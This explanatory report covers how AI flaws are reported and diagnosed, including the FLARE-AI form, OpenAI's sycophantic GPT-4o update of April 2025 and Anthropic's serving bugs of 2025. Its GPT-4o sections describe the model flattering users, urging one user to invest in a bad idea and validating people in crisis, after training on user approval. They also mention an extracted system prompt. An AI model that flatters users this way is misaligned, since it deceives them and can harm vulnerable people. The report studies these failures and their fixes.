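If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. The answers to the first two questions sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which later questions appear.

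The second step asks for the affected system, with an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, and for optional contact details. Later steps cover the impact, the description and the evidence. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The optional ones include session IDs, steps to reproduce the problem and statistics on how often it occurs. Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, after academics pointed out that flattery that looks minor in one conversation can be serious across millions.

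In FLARE-AI's last step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The report is machine-readable, meaning each answer has a standard label that software can recognize. These labels let a recipient's software sort reports by model or severity, and let FLARE-AI suggest the developer of the model the reporter named as a recipient. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report by default.

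Longpre and colleagues' sample report has some of the gaps they found in other forms. Its system field contains "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes, and its version field contains only "GPT-3.5-Turbo". An engineer has to read the free text to learn that the problem requires the API. The prevalence field contains "uncommon", with no count of attempts and failures.

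### Easy reporting against useful detail

Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more information. FLARE-AI makes most of the detail optional, so recipients get more information only if reporters choose to provide it. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and the "unknown" option. This provides some evidence that experts can use the form, but there is little evidence about ordinary users. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the form produces more reports, faster triage or more repairs, and leave those questions to future work.

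A detailed report can also be false. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes an AI-written report with a nonexistent function, an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. The curl project ended its bug bounty in February 2026. Reports later improved, but they kept arriving in large numbers, often as duplicates. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) likewise argues that the bottleneck in software security has moved from finding possible faults to judging which are real.

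Both are about ordinary software, where a maintainer can check a report against the code. A behavioral failure is harder to check because a real one may not recur on the next run. This is a reason to treat most details in a report as instructions for a test rather than proof. A session ID is stronger evidence because the developer can compare it with its own records.

FLARE-AI could add to the number of reports by making them easier to file. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that this could lead to a flood of reports, many of them minor.

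### Sending one report to several developers

Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for shared infrastructure to coordinate reports. Reporters currently have to notify each organization themselves, which may take a day or more for a dozen organizations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

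Sharing is most useful when the same cause affects several products, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of many models. It would have done little for Claude Code's forgetfulness, which came from a coding mistake in one company's program.

FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. One of its connections is to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for handling security reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's staff review each report and contact the affected companies about those that merit action. Neither announcement gives the number of reports received or faults repaired.

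In the US Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting program with a national database. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw almost exactly as FLARE-AI does, and members of the FLARE-AI group had advised on the bill. The bill would not require developers to repair anything. The committee unanimously sent it to the full House.

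### Grouping feedback automatically

Most everyday feedback is a sentence or two of open text, and a popular product receives more of it than staff can read. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes how Google sorts survey comments, which can reach thousands a month in one product area. The first system, begun in late 2022, used a separately trained classifier for each category. Few teams adopted it because labeling enough training examples took about as long as sorting the comments by hand.

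In the newer system, staff write a name and a plain-English description for each category, and Google's Gemini model sorts new comments into these categories every day. One team compared the model's results with a researcher's earlier sorting, then reworded its instructions where the two disagreed. Maddock and colleagues caution that this approach tends to be less accurate than trained classifiers, and that the same comment may get a different category on another run.

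Fixed categories can also be too broad for diagnosis. Google's "Poor performance" category covers slowness, bugs, broken features and competitors' better performance. A complaint about a forgetful assistant would probably be counted with complaints about loading times. If the count rose, the team would know there was a problem but have little idea where to look.

Software can instead derive the categories from the comments. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to summarize complaints from 621 dissatisfied participants, then assigned the summaries to 25 software-generated categories, allowing more than one per complaint. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used text clustering, which groups comments with similar wording, to sort clinicians' feedback about programs that write medical notes. One cluster of 54 comments was about medication errors, a topic specific enough to investigate.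 But the largest cluster, with 148 comments, mixed misspellings, invented information and several other faults. Another 22 comments praised the note-writing software for spelling "Restless Legs" correctly.

The researchers read the clusters and discarded four as uninformative, positive or irrelevant to safety. One of the four, a mostly positive group of 41, included a mention of transcription problems when an interpreter was present, so discarding a whole cluster can easily remove a report of a rare fault.

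All these methods group complaints by what people wrote, so they would probably separate complaints about Claude Code's forgetfulness from those about its usage limits, even though both probably had the same cause. Also counting complaints by release, access route and date might reveal the connection, but only if the product or the form records those details.

A developer also has to separate faults from personal preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical remarks from real conversations and had a model decide which should apply to every user who asks the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for instance, should not apply to other users. The model chose 47.9% of the remarks, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 decisions.

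A developer that uses a model to dismiss doubtful complaints may lose some of the most useful ones, where the user noticed an error that the model could not find by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested something close to this by planting errors in 2,000 answers and asking models to improve them. A strong model corrected 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with simulated user feedback, while a small model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. For the 205 cases that the strong model had corrected only with feedback, the researchers then showed an AI judge both versions without saying which was right. The judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

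## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a model to earn positive user feedback can also cause a failure. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it.

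Users noticed the chatbot's flattery. CNN (2025) described screenshots of it heaping praise on people, and VentureBeat reported that Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, was among those complaining. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by someone who had proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and encouraged the user to put $30,000 into it. The post included the prompt, so other people could try to reproduce the answer.

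OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, a change it made over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying," as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Sycophancy here means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty.

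OpenAI triaged the reports much faster than Anthropic triaged those about Claude Code's forgetfulness a year later. This was probably because the fault was obvious from a single reply and began on the date of a release that OpenAI knew about, even if its users didn't.

### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users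 like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

Engineers often test small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

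An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the comparison 2 points toward flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 1 point higher, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training makes flattery more common.

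OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part." A direct test would be to retrain the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, keep everything else the same and measure the flattery again. OpenAI's account doesn't report such a test. It does say that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

An earlier public explanation turned out to be wrong. When the prompt change went out, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison then published the old and new prompts, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to try to match the user's "vibe," and Willison at first assumed that this line had caused the flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that it hadn't, so the new prompt may have reduced the flattery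 without addressing its cause. Other observers said that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, after collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for years, had apparently never trained on it this way before. In its first statement, OpenAI described such data as a normal part of teaching its models, but in its later account it called the April reward "additional." Perhaps OpenAI had used the ratings before, but less directly.

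### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts without involving users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process.

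The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answered questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. A model that told an ordinary user that a bad idea was brilliant would not have failed any of these tests.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behavior with that of users who still had the old one. The company looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

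Expert testers also talk to each new model before launch to judge how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check." Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable test results. It released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

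A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, suggests the warning was clearer. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, which the newspaper describes as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If this account is right, a sycophancy evaluation might not have stopped the launch, because the company already had a fairly specific warning and gave more weight to the A/B tests.

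### User approval as cause and as evidence

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward in training and then as one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that has learned to earn more approval should do well on a test of approval, whether its answers have become more useful or merely more pleasing. A larger A/B test would not have distinguished between the two, because it would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

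The usual remedy is to keep some measure out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. For flattery, this could mean presenting the model with bad business plans or false beliefs and having graders other than its users judge whether it responded honestly. In its first statement, OpenAI instead proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with people who enjoy compliments at first but later tire of them. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and some people may be happy with flattery for months.

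Users also found the fault within days, so their feedback was useful. A/B tests may have missed it partly because they average over everyone, so a mild preference among many people can outweigh strong objections from a few. Written complaints can explain what the objection is, but public ones come from people who chose to post, so they give little idea of how common the problem is.

The people most at risk may not complain, because someone whose delusion the chatbot is confirming may well give it a thumbs-up. The Decoder reports that the Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The investigation covered much more than four days of one model, and it doesn't show that the April update caused any particular case.

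### Three repairs and the evidence for each

As a stopgap, OpenAI changed the model's prompt to tell it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI published no measurements comparing flattery under the old and new prompts. Both prompts are public only because someone extracted them, and outsiders had about a day to compare their effects before OpenAI began withdrawing the model.

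The rollback removed the update itself. The main evidence for this repair is that if the servers are running the old weights, whatever the new training added is gone. OpenAI stated on May 2 that ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic was using the earlier version. A CNN reporter then asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that no evidence supports anyone being a literal deity, though it offered to explore the idea as a metaphor. The answer is reassuring, but a single response is very little evidence of how often the model fails.

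A rollback also restores whatever was wrong with the previous version. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) date one of the first signs of trouble to March, weeks before the April update, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who had extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them. In his post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned whether the rollback had solved the problem and asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

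The comparison is harder still because OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). After the rollback, users may therefore have had the old weights with new instructions, and no published figures separate the two effects.

To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give expert testers more influence and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which should help users connect a new fault with a change in the model. OpenAI published scores for its next major model, but not an example of the new checks stopping a bad model, which would be the best evidence that this third repair works.

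### Sycophancy scores after the rollback

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. During training, the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made that score one of the rewards. The system card compares GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of conversations that could provoke flattery, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
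|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version scored 64% lower than GPT-4o in the offline test. In early A/B tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the improvement in conversations about psychosis and mania, this one appears at least as large in real use as offline. These results are the strongest published evidence that OpenAI reduced flattery, and they concern retraining rather than any of the emergency repairs.

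OpenAI called the real-traffic result preliminary and gave neither the number of replies it sampled nor the share that were sycophantic. It also did not publish a score for the withdrawn April version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed. The earlier difficulty also remained in a milder form, because OpenAI now used a sycophancy score both as a training target and as evidence of success. If the graders used in training and testing missed the same kinds of flattery, GPT-5 could have learned to flatter in ways that neither would detect. OpenAI did not report in the system card how different the graders were.

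Sycophancy is difficult to track in OpenAI's publications after GPT-5, because the system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and the ChatGPT update in August have no section on it. They do report on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In these tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation designed to draw out bad replies, and the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) for the everyday models and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the reasoning models.

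| Version | Everyday model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 95.3% |

Both columns improve and then get worse at GPT-5.5. For the reasoning models, the share of bad replies rose from 1.5% to 8.5% from one version to the next. OpenAI did not find the everyday model's decline statistically significant. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. They are also only a rough guide to flattery, since a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the model.

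OpenAI has since developed a test that does not rely on user approval. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. An AI grader then counts the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release. With a grader for flattery, this method could probably have caught the problem with the April update, because the flattery was common and appeared in ordinary conversations.

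In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior against what happened after GPT-5.4's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Across all the releases they studied, when the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, simulating deployment predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 using OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The method replaces only one reply at a time, so it may miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

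Outsiders could make rougher forecasts from public data. When OpenAI used 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection instead of its own recent data, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. That would be too imprecise to confirm a small improvement, but it should be enough to detect a change as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Outside checks of the 2025 rollback were much less systematic. CNN's, for example, consisted of a single question.

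### Whether a behavior problem has blocked a launch

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI faced a similar conflict with its ChatGPT update of August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the increase was statistically significant. The company released the model anyway because its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

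This decision resembles the one in April 2025 because a good online result again outweighed a warning from another test. It is easier to defend, though, because OpenAI counted bad responses this time rather than asking whether users liked the model. The difficult test may also exaggerate a change that hardly affects ordinary conversations. A lot depends on the size of the online experiment, which OpenAI did not give. If bad replies about self-harm occurred once in 10,000 responses, OpenAI would need roughly 78,000 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold increase. OpenAI has enough users to collect that many, but a small trial could easily miss the increase.

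There is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI now lets behavior tests delay the use of a model inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them as part of tighter security around a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they differ considerably from a test for flattery.

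There seems to be no public case of OpenAI blocking a launch over flattery or personality. Such a case wouldn't appear in a system card, because OpenAI publishes those for models it has decided to release.

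## Claude's three serving faults of August and September 2025

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o by restoring older weights. Going back to an older model would not have helped when Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, because the faults were in how the model was served, not in its weights.

Anthropic had once treated Claude's fixed weights as a good reason to doubt such complaints. Willison (2024), in *15th April 2024*, quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton replying to users who thought Claude 3 had declined since launch. Clinton said that identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file, and that the company didn't "see anywhere where drift could happen." That argument also assumes that the software running the model works correctly everywhere. By August 2025, Claude ran on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium),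 and customers could reach it through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

A few users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints grew in late August, and Anthropic began investigating. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), the complaints ranged from general remarks that Claude had become much worse to detailed bug reports. Anthropic's incident log listed two faults on September 9. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), published on September 17, described three overlapping faults, all in the serving stack.

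### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From August 5, a routing error sent some ordinary short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain why a server set up for long contexts would handle short ones badly.

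The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. An engineer trying to reproduce the fault through Vertex AI would have needed about 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

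Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the server that had handled the earlier request. The engineer Lockwood reads this as a way to save computation by reusing stored work from earlier in the conversation. But it also concentrated the errors on fewer people. If 50 people send 20 requests each and 0.8% of the 1,000 requests are misrouted, that makes eight misrouted requests. Scattered at random, they would give several people one odd answer each, which those people would probably forget. With sticky routing, one person might get all eight in a row while the other 49 notice nothing.

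Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because people send many messages, a fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users.

Stickiness also means that the usual calculation of how many test runs an engineer needs works only if each run is a new session. At a rate of 0.8%, about 373 independent runs give a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server, and at 16% it takes only 18. But if an engineer repeats a request within one conversation, every run may go to the same healthy server.

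### Foreign characters in English answers

On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimization sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English might have seen the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the answer. Other answers contained Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors.

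The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, Anthropic's largest models, until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It didn't affect customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

Anthropic had already told users about 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 in a notice of August 29, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) copies. It blamed an update to the serving software, which it had since rolled back for that model. The dates match those in the postmortem, so the notice and the postmortem probably describe the same fault. Willison (2025), in *30th August 2025*, thought the notice was notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

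If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 about five days before removing it from Sonnet 4. The notice mentioned "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling", but not foreign characters. Perhaps the engineers had found which update was responsible but didn't yet know what to look for in other models.

This was the easiest of the three faults to test for, because a program can count Thai characters in answers to English prompts. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but that check would miss a similar fault that produced only wrong English words.

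### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's software chooses each token by top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. To do this, the software has to find and sort the highest probabilities. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over dozens of chips, which have to exchange data before the software can sort them.

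In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when it should always choose that token. Engineers deployed a workaround for the missing token and later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision.

The model calculated its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format. The TPU's processors work natively in fp32, a 32-bit format, so the compiler (the program that translates the model's code into chip instructions) converted some operations to fp32 to make them faster. *Defeating the trainer-generator* explains that bf16 stores only 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, while fp32 stores 23.

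Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010. In bf16, both round to about 0.4004. An operation working in bf16 finds a tie and may pick the first token, while an operation working in fp32 picks the second. If later code assumes that the two operations agree, it can discard the token that should have won. (These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is of the kind Anthropic described.)

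By August 11, 2025, engineers had a short program that reproduced the mismatch. The program showed that the compiler was working as intended, because a setting enabled by default allowed the extra precision. On August 26, Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that corrected the mismatch and better handled tokens near the top-p threshold. The engineers removed the December workaround, believing they had fixed the problem that made it necessary.

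A second, underlying problem involved top-k, an operation that finds the k most probable tokens. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate version. A typical shortcut is to divide the candidates into groups and keep only the most probable one from each. This may drop a fairly probable token that shares a group with a better one, but the most probable token overall is always kept. An approximation of this kind should therefore lose only a few unlikely tokens, which hardly affects the text.

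A compiler bug sometimes made the approximate operation return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be missing. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The December workaround had also been hiding this bug, which nobody had known about.

Losing the top token can greatly change an answer. Suppose the four leading candidates have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. If the first one disappears and the software rescales the others, the second candidate's chance rises from 6% to 60%. The model then continues from a word it would rarely have produced.

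The bug was also hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When Anthropic's engineers wrote a small program to demonstrate the bug to the compiler's developers, the program gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

### Hiding a fault and repairing it

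The table shows the status of the two problems after each change to the sampling code. It is based on the assumption that the rollback restored the old code, including its workaround, as a rollback normally would.

| Sampling code | Precision mismatch | Bug in approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 version, with the workaround | Present but hidden | Present but hidden |
| Rewritten version of August 26, 2025 | Corrected | Exposed |
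| Old version, restored in September | Present but hidden | Present but hidden |
| Later version with exact top-k | Corrected | Bypassed |

The workaround apparently worked for more than eight months. Someone measuring only how often users lost the top token would have thought the problem was fixed, and for users it more or less was. The trouble began when the engineers found a real cause, the precision mismatch, and assumed it was the only one. The mismatch could explain the missing tokens and was worth correcting, but that didn't mean the workaround was no longer needed.

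A more direct test would have run the new code without the workaround and checked whether the top token ever went missing. It would have had to use TPUs and cover the batch sizes and model configurations that customers' requests produce, because the bug appeared only with some of them. The August 26 release in effect served as this test, with customers' requests as the input.

Rolling back was the right emergency measure because it protected users quickly, even though it probably just hid the bug again. Anthropic later made a more durable repair by switching to exact top-k, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. Its engineers had found that the exact operation was no longer prohibitively slow. The company also moved some other operations to fp32.

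Exact top-k doesn't repair the compiler either, and at the time of the postmortem Anthropic was still working on a fix with the compiler's developers. But Claude no longer uses the faulty operation, so the fault should not affect its answers even if nobody corrects it. The workaround had protected users only as long as nobody removed it. Anthropic disclosed one small side effect of the switch. Tokens close to the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it, so a few customers who set their own threshold might want to adjust it.

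The extent of the bug is less certain. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, its smallest model, and rolled that model back on September 4. Opus 3 users then reported problems that matched the bug, and Anthropic rolled that model back on September 12. Anthropic never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too, as a sensible precaution. Without a failure rate from before the Sonnet 4 rollback, nobody can tell whether it fixed anything.

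### Why confirmation took weeks

Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Together they looked like random decline, with some users reporting serious problems while others saw nothing unusual. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

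Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with its own recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change because it was routine. A list of every product change alongside a daily count of complaints might have helped, but it wouldn't have shown which change caused the complaints, since Anthropic had made two other faulty changes only a few days before.

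The company's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, and Anthropic later said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. An example with invented numbers shows how hard it was to detect the routing fault with evaluations. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally succeeds at 70% of test tasks but at only 20% when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall success rate falls to 69.6%. The formula for comparing two versions gives about 207,000 runs of each to detect that drop reliably. If 16% are affected, the rate falls to 62%, and about 550 runs of each are enough.

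Noise can explain why the tests missed the routing fault in early August, but it is a weaker explanation for the end of the month. By then a moderately large test should have shown a clear drop, if its requests went through the same load balancer as everyone else's. A test that sends its requests straight to a known server can't detect a routing error, however many times it runs. A test's hardware and settings also affect its results. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the system configuration alone.

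Another reason the evaluations missed the faults is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If it writes one wrong token while solving a math problem, it may notice, correct itself and still reach the right answer. A test that scores only the final answer counts this as a success, even though a user would have read a strange sentence or waited longer.

Much of what failed was ordinary software, which engineers can test without judging Claude's answers. They can send a short request and check which group of servers receives it, which would probably have caught the routing error on the first day. They can also give the approximate and exact versions of top-k the same list of probabilities and compare the results. This test is less certain to catch the fault, because it would have passed on an ordinary processor and perhaps also on a TPU if the batch size didn't trigger the fault.

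### When each repair reached users

| Fault | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests on long-context servers | Corrected routing | First deployed September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18 |
| Foreign characters and syntax errors | Rollback of the configuration | September 2; Opus models free of the fault from August 28 |
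| Missing top token | Rollback, followed by exact top-k | Haiku 3.5 on September 4; Opus 3 on September 12; no date given for Sonnet 4 |

Bedrock and Vertex AI appear only in the first row because the other two faults never affected them.

On September 9, Anthropic marked the routing fault as resolved in its incident log and gave September 4 as the fault's last day. But the corrected routing didn't reach all of its own platform until as late as September 16. The remaining errors may have been very rare by September 9, but Anthropic published no failure rate from after the repair. That rate should be easy to measure for a routing error, since the company can count the short requests that still reach long-context servers.

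Anthropic promised three broader changes. It said it would keep improving the evaluations it had developed to distinguish working software from broken software more reliably. It would also run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, the change most likely to catch another routing error, and build faster tools for investigating users' reports. The company gave no figures for how small a decline the new evaluations can detect.

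When users complained about Claude Code again the following spring, Anthropic could "immediately confirm" that its API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. The new checks may have made this possible, but changes to the coding product caused those complaints, so they didn't test whether the checks can find a serving fault.

### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company said that these limits made the faults harder to find and reproduce. The limits are justified because people give Claude confidential code, medical questions and details about friends who never agreed to share them. A developer that lifted such limits whenever quality seemed to slip would do so fairly often, and many of the complaints would turn out not to involve a fault.

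It isn't clear how much the limits on reading conversations slowed the investigation, and the effect probably differed by fault. Engineers can find a routing error in records of which server handled each request, without reading any text. A program can search answers for unexpected characters and report only a count. Even the exact conversation might not have helped much with the missing token, because the same prompt could work perfectly the next time. Reading conversations would probably have been most useful for sorting vague complaints. An engineer who could see that one "dumber" answer contained Thai and another had lost track of the question would have suspected more than one fault much earlier.

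Users who choose to submit feedback give engineers permission to see some of this evidence. Anthropic asked people to use the bug-report command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, and it said detailed reports had helped it isolate the faults. For example, user reports led the company to Opus 3, which it hadn't yet connected with the top-k bug.

But submitted conversations can't show how often a model fails, so developers have to measure that with production tests or automatic counts. Some of the most useful reporters, such as programmers whose employers forbid them to share code, may also be unable to submit conversations.

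Developers can publish some evidence without using anyone's conversations. A subscriber asked for change logs, routing percentages and rollout times in I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025). The writer wasn't satisfied with Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality on purpose, because many subscribers were paying $200 a month and the decline had overlapped with new usage limits. The postmortem supplied many of those details eight days later. Users could then compare the dates of the faults with the days they had noticed problems, although they still had to trust the company's figures.

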